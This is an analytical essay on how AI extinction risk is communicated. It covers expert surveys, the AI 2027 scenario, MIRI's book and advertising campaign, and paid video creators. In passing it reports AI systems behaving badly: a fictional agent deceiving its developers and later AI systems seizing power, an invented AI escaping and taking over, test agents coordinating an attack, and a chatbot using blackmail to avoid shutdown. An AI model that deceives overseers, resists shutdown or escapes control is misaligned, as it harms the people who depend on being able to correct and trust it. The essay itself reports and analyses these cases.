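Her objection to the small sample is weaker than her objection to the low response rate. If the 162 people are a random sample of the respondents, the share of all respondents who would give at least 10 per cent is probably within about eight points of the measured share. But random selection would not correct for any difference between the respondents and the 83 per cent of people who did not respond.

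Critics of the 2023 survey focused on that gap. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she had ignored her invitation, as she generally does when strangers email to ask for more work. She guessed that the respondents were likely to be junior or "keen to have their voices heard". Grace and her colleagues looked at seniority and found that it made little difference to the answers about extremely bad outcomes.

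Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to the critics at length in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. About 95 per cent of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the end, so few sceptics could have quit in disgust. Respondents also received $50, which gave them a reason to take part that was unrelated to fear of AI.

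Her best evidence is that respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people had the same median, 5 per cent, as everyone else. If worried researchers had inflated the result by volunteering in large numbers, the median should have been lower among those who had given the subject little thought.

Grace also conceded that experts' answers shift with the wording of the questions and that some non-response bias is hard to eliminate. She accepted that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary because some respondents seem to have had other disasters in mind, a problem that applies directly to the slogan.

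Another worry is that people who say 5 per cent may just mean "very unlikely". In a separate study of forecasts, researchers gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's extinction estimates were nearly a million times lower than the usual ones. Grace replied that the effect was extreme and that, as far as she knew, researchers had observed it only once. She also thought that someone with a tiny probability in mind would write 0 or 1 per cent instead of 5. That is sensible, but such a large difference is a reason not to treat anyone's exact percentage as a measurement.

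### The larger survey

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six publication venues instead of two. It wrote to about 20,000 people, and 2,778 took part.

| What respondents estimated | 2022: answers and median | 2023: answers and median | Gave at least 10 per cent in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 559; 5% | 2,704; 5% | 38% (48% in 2022) |
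| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 149; 5% | 1,321; 5% | 47% |
| The same, through human inability to control AI | 162; 10% | 661; 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | Not asked | 655; 5% | 41% |

When four times as many people answered the question behind the slogan, the result was nearly the same. Harris and Raskin had made a large claim on thin evidence, and better evidence later supported most of it. But on the question that everyone answered, the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10 per cent fell by ten percentage points in a year that included the release of ChatGPT, the pause letter and the talk.

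Other answers in the same survey were harder to turn into slogans and got less attention. Fifty-five per cent of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. More respondents wanted global AI progress to go faster (39 per cent) than slower (35 per cent). A researcher can give catastrophe a 10 per cent chance, think the public is confused and still want faster progress, perhaps because they consider an extremely good outcome more likely.

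That balance may have changed since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The result is only loosely comparable with the 2023 one, because the earlier question asked about the speed of AI progress as a whole. AI Impacts ran its own survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as coming soon.

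Some critics reject any attempt to put a probability on extinction from AI. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called such a number "a hunch with a percent sign" and argued that averaging many hunches only produces another hunch. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, so there is no record to calculate from. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the same objection. Grace and her colleagues partly agree, writing that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth".

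Grace answers that the survey refutes a different claim, that nobody who works in AI is worried. It does, since thousands of answers establish that concern is common among researchers. But they do not establish that the danger is 5 or 10 per cent, although the comparison with the plane encourages people to read the figure that way.

### A story with a year in the title

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. In 2021 Kokotajlo had written *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast that got enough right about chatbots to earn him a reputation. His co-authors on *AI 2027* were Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, a successful competitive forecaster. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

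The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI agents to speed up its own AI research. Early in 2027 the agents become better programmers than any human, and by autumn they are doing nearly all the research. Staff then find signs that the newest agent, Agent-4, is deceiving them. A committee has to decide whether to keep using it while a Chinese rival is only months behind. In one ending, the committee keeps using it, and the AI systems cooperate with people until they no longer need human help, then kill nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and builds systems it can check, and a handful of people end up with enormous power.

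The authors gave several reasons for writing this way. The heads of the leading AI companies were predicting AGI within about five years, yet hardly anyone had described a plausible path through it. Writing month by month made the authors decide what each actor would know and do next, which exposed gaps that a general argument could hide. Dated predictions would also let others check afterwards who had been right. The authors also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played governments and companies.

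Every detail added to a story makes the whole sequence of events less probable, but it can also make the story feel more believable. AI Impacts suspected this tendency when survey respondents gave a higher estimate for a narrower question than for a broad one.

The year in the title needed qualification from the start. The authors have explained that 2027 was their modal year for AGI, meaning the single most likely one, and that their medians were later. The median falls after the mode when a forecast has a long tail of later years. Someone might give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2028. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

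### The launch

Kevin Roose wrote about the scenario in the *New York Times* on the day it appeared, under the headline *This A.I. Forecast Predicts Storms Ahead*. Kokotajlo and Alexander discussed it for about three hours on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, which many people in the industry follow. On the website, charts beside the text changed as readers scrolled through the months.

Videos then took the story to people who would never read it. In July 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours released *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a half-hour retelling that drew millions of views. Independent YouTube channels and the BBC World Service made their own versions. The story was easy to film because it had a chronological plot, characters and two endings, unlike the safety researchers' older examples about traffic in San Francisco.

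Yoshua Bengio publicly recommended the scenario. Its most powerful known reader is Vice-President JD Vance, who told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025, three months after his speech at the Paris summit, that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became dangerous, Vance said he did not know, and wondered whether China would pause too. The committee in the story faces the same dilemma, so he had evidently understood the plot. He also still saw AI development as a race, a view the plot does much to reinforce.

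### The curve behind the date

In Roose's article, Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for AI, said the forecast did not seem "grounded in scientific evidence". The most detailed criticism came that June in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by a physicist who writes as titotal.

One of the models extrapolated the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system can complete. That length had been doubling every few months. In part of their simulations, the authors assumed that each doubling would take about 10 per cent less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes five months. The second takes 4.5, the third 4.05, and so on, and the total for infinitely many doublings is

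5 + 5(0.9) + 5(0.9)² + … = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

The curve therefore reaches tasks of unlimited length in a little over four years, whether AI starts from tasks of one hour or one second. Titotal objected that an assumption this powerful needed much better support, and also found mismatches between the model's written description and its code. Lifland acknowledged and corrected several of the errors, but defended the idea that progress would accelerate, partly because AI would help with the research. The group replaced the model at the end of 2025.

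This was a serious flaw in the published calculation, but it mattered less to the forecast, because the authors had also relied on their own judgement. Few people who watched the videos can have known that there was a model.

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, challenged the scenario's plot rather than its date. He argued that it gives the hostile AI astonishing new abilities while leaving everyone else with roughly today's defences, although the same technology should also improve medicine and computer security.

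### What a moving date does to credibility

The forecasts first moved to later dates. By November 2025 Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported the change under the headline *Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted. At that speed, events the scenario put at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029.

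The forecasts then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 reported that all its authors now expected AI to become capable of replacing the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50 per cent chance of that happening before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. They gave AI a chance of between 35 and 65 per cent of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

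Some people feared in 2023 that a missed date would discredit later warnings. Researchers have studied this "cry wolf" effect with real weather warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where false alarms had been more common. The psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found a smaller effect in an experiment on weather decisions, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), and also found that people made better decisions when the forecast included a probability. People have little experience judging forecasts of superintelligence, though, whereas they receive many tornado warnings in a lifetime.

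Forecasters reply that an honest forecaster has to change the date when the evidence changes. If a forecast slips by a year every year, the forecaster should have noticed the pattern and corrected for it. Dates that move later on slow progress and earlier on fast progress look more like someone paying attention, and the AI Futures Project published its reasons both times. This defence is convincing to anyone who has followed the revisions, but someone who saw only the video in 2025 and *The Guardian*'s headline in 2026 would reasonably conclude that the forecasters had predicted a catastrophe and then postponed it.

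The headline also combined two separate events. In *AI 2027*, AI surpasses people in 2027, but the deaths come in 2030 and only in one of the endings. A reader who thinks it predicted extinction in 2027 will consider it wrong once that year ends, even if the technical forecast comes true.

A successful campaign could also make the forecast look wrong. The authors want governments and companies to slow down, and their latest forecast assumes that nobody slows down much. If campaigners win a substantial slowdown in 2027, superhuman AI researchers will not arrive on schedule, and sceptics will be able to cite the missed date as proof that the danger was imaginary. Many people remember the millennium computer bug as a false alarm, although programmers had spent years fixing it.

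### A percentage and a year

Both hooks were memorable. Three years after the talk, reporters were still using the aeroplane comparison to explain the 10 per cent figure. The scenario's title has also become the name of an outlook. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with the AI Futures Project, describes a forecasting survey as tracking "an 'AI 2027 worldview'", in which automated AI research leads to a surge in AI abilities and so to a range of dangers.

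The survey slogan would have been more accurate if its makers had used the wording of the question. The title *AI 2027* suited a story but was a poor summary of the beliefs behind it. Both left out information about uncertainty, which the people who knew the details had written down where few would look.

Errors in the survey figure are easy to find because the wording and data are public, but they are hard to eliminate because a correction has to explain a median, a random subset and the difference between extinction and disempowerment. Even careful users make mistakes. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, quotes the question correctly but attributes the result to 738 conference "attendees", when 559 published authors had answered it. Shendruk made a similar mistake while attacking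 such numbers, first reporting that an Anthropic scientist had put the risk at more than 10 per cent "within the next decade", then giving the deadline as 2030 a few lines later.

*AI 2027* gained a correcting note about the modal year on its website in November 2025, but the title could not be changed and the note could not reach the millions who had seen the videos. Still, the forecast can be checked when its date arrives, and forecasting surveys can score the steps towards it before then. A 10 per cent chance with no deadline is compatible with any outcome, so nobody can ever show that it was right or wrong. Staff at MIRI thought that the public would reject the rest of a story if one part proved false, and they left dates out of their own publicity.

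## MIRI's blunt message, its book and its 2026 advertisements

MIRI's staff kept dates out of their publicity but toned down almost nothing else. Until about 2022, the institute mainly did alignment research. MIRI (2025) describes its later work as raising an alarm about the race to superintelligence. It changed course because it thought the research was progressing too slowly, and it now states on its website that alignment is "not on track to be solved" before the leading companies build superintelligence. Few people outside the field had read the institute's papers, and it now needed to reach legislators and television audiences.

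### The 2024 strategy

In MIRI's 2024 communications strategy, Gretta Duleba, then its communications manager, said the aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems, worldwide. MIRI still hoped that humanity would eventually build superhuman AI, once it knew how to do so safely. In the meantime, it asked governments and laboratories for an "off-switch", meaning rules and controls on computing power that would let them stop dangerous development if they later decided to.

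Duleba based the plan on her expectation that legislators, who build coalitions by trading concessions, would weaken any bill into a compromise that saved nobody. She thought they would pass strong enough laws only if they truly understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, "including their children". MIRI therefore wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, while other campaigners hoped to shift it.

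MIRI's main audience was policymakers and their staff. Some of them cannot check a technical argument themselves, so MIRI also wanted to reach the people they ask for advice, particularly national security specialists used to thinking about risk. It did not expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts and did not think it had to. The general public mattered because elected officials want to please voters. Most of the material for these audiences would be introductory, but MIRI also kept talking to highly technical people, who make the most committed advocates and are the only ones able to hold its arguments to a high standard.

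Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and not to lose credibility by seeming weird, but she refused for three reasons. First, many other groups already took the pragmatic approach. She wrote that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but softened their views in public, which left hardly anyone to argue the candid position. Second, she thought audiences were numb to ordinary politics and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Third, MIRI was asking for so much that only the full message could motivate anyone to do it. She accepted that, in the short term, some people would discount MIRI or stop inviting it.

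The last reason is the best, since officials who have heard only about misuse will not ask for a worldwide halt. The claim about private agreement is harder to assess, although David Krueger's account of extinction as a taboo subject makes it believable for some researchers. Others are less worried than MIRI, and they are not watering down their message when they give the lower estimates they believe. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that most people in AI safety, himself included, are uncertain and confused, and put the chance of catastrophe at perhaps 5, 15 or 30 per cent. He put MIRI's estimate at around 95 to 99 per cent, though he noted that MIRI is cagey about the number.

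The strategy also divided MIRI's output into "rock" and "wave" content. Rock content, such as a book or a website, stays useful for years. Wave content follows the daily news and appears mostly on social media and in the press. Duleba imagined a stranger who hears about MIRI on a talk show (wave), looks it up and reads the book (rock), then subscribes to a newsletter and keeps seeing reminders (wave). MIRI mapped this cycle to see where it was losing people and found gaps nearly everywhere. It decided to start with rock content: a new website, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would have to leave out.

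MIRI also said it would not organise protests, which it thought other groups did better. It would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because it believed that by the time anyone could demonstrate the most worrying ones, it would be too late. It also would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, since his time and energy were already a bottleneck, and it hoped to find another spokesperson.

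The first of these decisions did not last. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asks people to pledge to march if 100,000 others do the same. The organisers will not hold the march if pledges fall short, because they think a small one can send the wrong message. This condition spares them an embarrassing turnout, but it also means the press would have no march to cover even if 60,000 people were willing to join one.

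### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. The title is a nearly complete frame in Robert Entman's sense. It gives the problem and the cause, and it readily implies the remedy, which is that nobody may build it. The word "anyone" also counters the idea of a race with China, because there is no advantage in finishing first if the outcome is the same whoever builds it.

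The book's title leaves out a condition: the claim is about superintelligence built with anything like current methods and current understanding. Peter Doocy had left out the same condition when he quoted Yudkowsky at the White House in 2023.

In the first part, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training an AI to pursue a goal does not reliably produce an AI that wants that goal. Their main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people evolved to want food, sex and status, and some now use contraception or join monasteries. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to an imaginary chatbot called Mink, whose makers train it to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat for ever. With one complication, it prefers artificial conversation partners and kills the real ones. With more complications,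 it wants things nobody would have guessed from its training, just as nobody would have predicted the peacock's tail. Mink tells its makers what they want to hear until it is powerful enough to act on its own goals.

In the second part, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it and eventually takes over the world. The third part proposes a treaty under which governments would monitor large collections of AI chips and ban research that makes training more efficient. As in Yudkowsky's TIME essay, they would enforce the ban with military strikes if a rogue state refused to comply.

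### Selling the book

The book gave editors a publication date to time stories around and two authors to interview. Soares announced it on LessWrong four months ahead and asked readers to order early. Publishers and bookshops use advance orders to decide how many copies to print and stock, and the orders count towards first-week sales, when a book has its best chance of reaching a bestseller list. The book did reach the *New York Times* list, so later coverage could call it a bestseller. But because a pre-order drive concentrates several months of demand in a few days, a place on the list is weak evidence of how many people outside the movement bought it.

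The media kit for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplied journalists with covers, portraits and quotations, most of which anyone could reuse without permission. It also included designs for a billboard in San Francisco and for advertisements on the news site Semafor, whose readers include many people in politics and business. Yudkowsky discussed the book on two *New York Times* podcasts, Ezra Klein's and *Hard Fork*, and he and Soares appeared together on Sam Harris's podcast. These long interviews suited the message better than a television segment would have, because the hosts had time to ask why an AI would want to kill anybody.

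The endorsements were the most impressive part of the publicity. Endorsers included Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House national security official; the security expert Bruce Schneier; and the actors Stephen Fry and Mark Ruffalo. MIRI had wanted to reach national security advisers, and several former ones endorsed the book. Bart Selman, the Cornell computer scientist who had played down an AI takeover in 2015, now called it "essential reading".

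Many of these people praised the book's clarity or importance without accepting its conclusion. Bernanke called it "clearly written and compelling" and wrote of risks that AI "could pose". Yoshua Bengio said only that exploring such possibilities helps to surface critical risks. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote that he was sceptical that AI was heading towards human extinction, but that the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. A shopper who sees these names under that title could easily assume that they all expect everyone to die. Still, the endorsements are good evidence that such blunt language does not drive away every respectable reader.

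### What reviewers thought

*The Guardian*'s reviewer found the book clear even though its conclusion was hard to accept. Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* thought its arguments were superficially appealing but fatally flawed, and Stephen Marche complained in the *New York Times* about its tangents and parables.

The most useful criticism came from people who already took the danger seriously. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the book's argument depends on AI improving very suddenly, since otherwise people could learn from earlier failures, yet Yudkowsky and Soares hardly argue for this. Scott Alexander made the same complaint on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, about the book's story of Sable, an AI that becomes dangerous through an invented "parallel scaling technique", which lets it get much smarter by using more chips at once. He saw this as an extra assumption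 that turns the gradual process moderates expect, with many competing AIs, into the sudden leap that MIRI expects. He argued that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a leap is likely, this is their main disagreement with everyone else and they should have defended it at length.

He also thought the plot had too many twists. Sable hacks cryptocurrency, recruits people who believe it is their boyfriend and releases a disease that causes cancer, and each episode gives the reader another chance to decide that it all sounds crazy. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he was comparing the story with his own, but the criticism is fair. The book warns that Sable is only an example. But many readers will remember a frightening story best, and an invented technique in it gives sceptics an easy reason to dismiss the more general argument.

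Alexander also doubted that most people who dismiss AI risk have found a flaw in the reasoning. They hear many claims that would change everything if true, such as that sperm counts are collapsing or that all the insects are dying, and they cannot investigate each one, so they carry on as before. This habit has often served people well and would have prevented the forced sterilisations that followed the panic over overpopulation, but it also left many people unprepared for COVID-19. He suggested that a more convincing book might have explained why AI deserves to be an exception. Yudkowsky and Soares focus mostly on why AI would have the wrong goals, and a reader can follow that argument and still do nothing.

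Despite this, Alexander called the book impressive and said he would recommend it to ordinary people as an introduction. He was also unwilling to predict that Yudkowsky would fail as a publicist. Years earlier, Yudkowsky had written a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction to teach people to reason better. Alexander and others had gently suggested that this was a poor use of his time, but hundreds of thousands of people read it, and Alexander still meets students working on AI safety who privately admit that it drew them in. But the story recruited young people to do research, while the book is meant to get governments to sign a treaty, which would take more than a few hundred gifted converts.

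MIRI seems to accept that it is unlikely to succeed. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a MIRI employee defended trying many "weird things" that each have a small chance of working. The fundraiser, MIRI's first in six years, took place a few months after the book came out. MIRI sought $6 million and raised just over $1.8 million, enough to secure all the matching money available.

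### "Do Not Accept"

In November 2026 MIRI began an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic. Its website, *Do not accept*, imitates the terms and conditions that people click through without reading. It begins "AI companies are deciding our future" and then lists the terms the companies have signed everyone up for: that their AIs are already escaping control, that they don't understand how these systems work and keep breaking their safety commitments, that the technology "will very likely kill everyone", and that nobody can stop because someone else might build it first. Each term has a link below it reading "You don't have to accept this", and visitors can add their names at the end.

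The format shifts the focus from danger to consent. Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched may still resent a few companies for making such decisions without asking anyone. The format also mentions the companies in every line, which addresses Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru's earlier objection that warnings about powerful digital minds left companies out.

MIRI had more material than in 2024. Under the first term, the site describes an OpenAI test in which about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another set up their own message board, and around 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Another entry describes how Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development that it could not make safe, then dropped the promise in 2026. Readers can check both events, and neither depends on a thought experiment. To answer the claim that nobody can stop, MIRI cites the nuclear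 non-proliferation treaty, a Reagan-Gorbachev summit, and the small number of firms that make advanced chips, which governments could monitor.

Some of the other evidence is weaker than the claims it supports. For "very likely kill everyone", the site leads with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, whose signatories called extinction a risk but gave no probability. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed it, and neither has said that extinction is very likely. To show that companies do not understand their systems, the site quotes Noam Shazeer, co-inventor of the design behind today's chatbots, who credited the success of some architectures to "divine benevolence". That was a joke at the end of a short technical paper comparing versions of one component. The joke contains some truth, since researchers often find out what works before they know why, but a visitor who looks it up may feel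 tricked. This matters more to MIRI than to most advertisers because its strategy relies on a reputation for straight talk.

The campaign's film caused an argument on LessWrong within a day or so of the launch. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, reported plans to show it in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York, but doubted that it would convince anyone new to the subject. The film tells viewers that superintelligence threatens everything they love without explaining what superintelligence is or why it is a threat. In rcc's view, an emotional appeal should link a feeling to a cause and then to something the viewer can do, but this film makes people feel bad about extinction, which they already opposed, and then asks them to stop superintelligence. rcc also suggested that few people who saw an advertisement saying that scientists are trying to kill them would visit its website for the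 details.

Two readers defended the film. Caleb Biddulph pointed out that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know from *The Terminator* that machines might kill everybody, so the film could appeal to emotion first and give reasons later. Safety researchers had spent years trying to keep the Terminator out of the newspapers. Seth Herd thought any advertising was better than none, because in a culture where people advertise everything they care about, a lack of advertisements suggests that few people are worried. The critic answered that most people's idea of AI comes from bad help-desk chatbots, which makes *The Terminator* seem more far-fetched.

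Nobody in the exchange had any data. The defenders are right that a cinema advertisement is wave content, which only has to make people curious enough to look for the rest. But under MIRI's own strategy, strong laws depend on people understanding why misaligned AI would kill them, and the advertisement leaves out the reason. Viewers cannot click on a link in a cinema, so its success depends on how many of them look up the website themselves.

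### Does "Super Intelligence" confuse people?

The same critic guessed that many viewers would confuse superintelligence with President Trump's new name for AI. On 29 September 2026, six weeks before the film appeared, Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order applies the new name to whatever American law already defines as AI, including ordinary software that makes predictions or recommendations. The president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a better definition.

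Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) pointed out that the order's definition of super intelligence is almost the opposite of the established meaning. A ban on super intelligence that used the order's definition would also cover spam filters.

Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traced the idea of renaming AI to July 2025, when Trump complained that the technology was not artificial but "pure genius". The renaming was also meant to improve AI's image. According to Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley feared that public hostility to AI and data centres would slow the industry, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had begun calling data centres "super intelligence factories". The White House uses "super intelligence"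 for a technology it says will make America rich, while MIRI uses the term for one it says will kill everyone. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) described the same split, citing Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the clearest statement of the pessimistic side.

The documented confusion is narrower than what was feared. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found State Department and Energy Department pages that use both names, sometimes in the same announcement. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for systems close to true superintelligence, which would preserve the older meaning. The public has not adopted the new name either. In a YouGov poll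 that Lawler reported, 53 per cent preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 per cent preferred "super intelligence".

The officials who have to use the term are confused by it, but nobody has shown that viewers of MIRI's film are. Biddulph doubted that anyone who ignores AI news would have heard of the renaming. That was a reasonable guess in early November, but it becomes less likely to be right each time an official uses the term on television. Adding a one-sentence definition to the film would be easy and would remove the problem.

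### The case for candour and the case for diplomacy

Soares also argued for candour in a June 2025 LessWrong essay, on the grounds that listeners take their cue from the speaker's manner. He thought that a speaker who seems embarrassed to mention extinction teaches the audience that the belief is embarrassing, and that people often respond seriously when someone states the risk plainly, as a serious matter. If he is right, an advocate who raises the risk hesitantly with a senator and gets a cool reception would be wrong to conclude that the senator was not ready to hear about it.

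Candour also helps advocates build support for a halt before they need one. If they tell officials only about the risks those officials will readily accept, they may win several laws but have no support when they need a halt. They would then have to explain why they had never mentioned the main danger.

The diplomats' best reply is that ministers, professors and company executives can do things that bloggers cannot, and many of them would refuse to be publicly associated with somebody who predicts that everyone will die. The heads of three leading AI companies signed the one-sentence statement of 2023 because it asked so little of them. Moderates may also need the trust of people inside the companies to learn what those companies are building. And if MIRI's certainty is mistaken, stating it candidly would spread a mistake and perhaps delay medical advances.

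Astral Codex Ten observes that both sides say what they honestly believe, and that each also thinks its own message is better public relations. Both should be a little suspicious of that coincidence. They disagree mostly about the odds of catastrophe. If the odds are 95 per cent, a law that cuts the risk by a tenth is nearly useless, and losing a few invitations hardly matters. The same law is worth having if the odds are 10 per cent, and a reputation for exaggeration could then do more harm than good. Advice on tone cannot settle that disagreement, and it makes little sense to ask someone at either end to adopt the other's message. A movement can use both kinds of speaker, provided that the moderates say openly where they disagree with MIRI and MIRI stops treating moderation as cowardice.

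### The charge of incitement

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw an incendiary device at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to a gate but injured nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man later that morning at OpenAI's offices. Prosecutors charged him over the attack and alleged that he was carrying a document that opposed AI and discussed human extinction. This allegation concerns his views and does not establish that any particular book, speech or advertisement led him to act.

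Supporters of faster AI development nevertheless blamed people who warn of extinction. Altman wrote that day that he had underestimated the power of words and narratives, and asked for calmer language. The serious form of the charge is that if a speaker tells a large audience that a handful of named people are about to kill their children, a listener may decide that attacking those people is self-defence, even if nobody has called for violence. One goal of Duleba's strategy was for policymakers to understand the danger in almost those terms.

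The protest group PauseAI condemned the attack. It confirmed that the accused had been a member of its public chat server but said he had no role in the organisation. Yudkowsky and Soares have long argued that private violence would be wrong and also useless, because an attack on one executive leaves every other laboratory at work and makes governments less willing to listen. They want a treaty because they believe only law can prevent extinction. Critics often blur the distinction between private violence and legal enforcement by quoting the book's passages about governments bombing data centres to enforce a treaty. Astral Codex Ten said the book should have given those passages less prominence, because hostile readers were certain to seize on them.

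The charge of incitement fails under American law. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969, speech has counted as incitement only when the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A book that recommends a treaty, voting and peaceful protest falls far short of that standard.

The moral version is harder to dismiss, but it would rule out true warnings as well as false ones, because any warning of a great danger with identifiable causes could provoke an unstable listener. It would also rule out Altman's 2023 statement that the worst outcome of AI was "lights out for all of us". Critics can fairly ask campaigners to reject violence before an attack as well as after one, and to direct their anger at decisions and laws. The "Do Not Accept" site, which appeared seven months later, directs anger at companies, and the action it offers visitors is submitting a name and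 an email address.

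## Paid video creators, funded journalism and the industry's reply

MIRI began advertising later than other safety groups, which had been paying for attention since at least 2025, mostly by sponsoring online video creators. In 2023, campaigners had argued about which interviews to accept. Sponsors don't have to wait for an invitation and can choose a presenter who already has an audience.

### Who pays the creators

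In April 2026 the *Washington Post* investigated the funding behind warnings about AI risk. Its article, which also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, described a change of strategy. For a decade, wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously. This had put sympathetic people in laboratories, universities and the American government, but it had not persuaded the public. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk last among possible worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

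The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 video projects through an accelerator launched in 2025, whose application form gave a budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, including former climate activists and someone who had made videos about books. Fellows had to devote 60 per cent of their output in those weeks to AI's impact on society, but they chose how to frame the subject and could meet the quota without ever mentioning extinction. Janet Oganah, a fellow whose TikTok audience is about 70 per cent women, posts mainly about AI and jobs.

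ControlAI had an obvious reason to pay established YouTube channels: they could reach far more people than its own. All the videos on ControlAI's channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One paid collaboration with another channel got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode of the science series *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. These view counts show the reach of an established channel but don't measure the quality of the message, since *SciShow* already had an audience that watches whatever it releases.

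Viewers of the *SciShow* episode could find out who had paid for it, but a critic at fromjason.xyz objected that ControlAI was the video's "financier", which felt different from a sponsor supporting a video that would have existed anyway. The objection is reasonable because ControlAI cares a great deal what people hear about AI, unlike, say, a mattress company sponsoring a video about volcanoes. Naming the sponsor doesn't tell viewers how much it shaped the argument.

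Hank Green, the author and YouTuber behind *SciShow*, replied that he wants his viewers to hear a variety of views. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He himself leaned towards the view that "it's silly to think AI would kill us". ControlAI had therefore paid for a video from someone who doubts its main claim, which is decent evidence that the sponsorship did not change his opinion.

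Creators also have their own reasons to exaggerate, whoever pays them. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. It flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. The detail was real, but the researchers had deliberately removed the model's legitimate options and had never seen such behaviour in ordinary use. Safety researchers had once complained about picture editors using Terminator images, and now had allies who chose titles in a similar way.

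Some contracts give creators less freedom. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute began a campaign called Protect What's Human, with up to $8 million for television, streaming and social media advertising, starting in five states. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese article whose title asks who is manufacturing anxiety about AI, examined the campaign's recruitment page for creators. The public relations firm in charge wanted builders, teachers, parents and veterans. They would work from a common framework and be paid for each post after 10 to 15 working days, regardless of how many followers they had.

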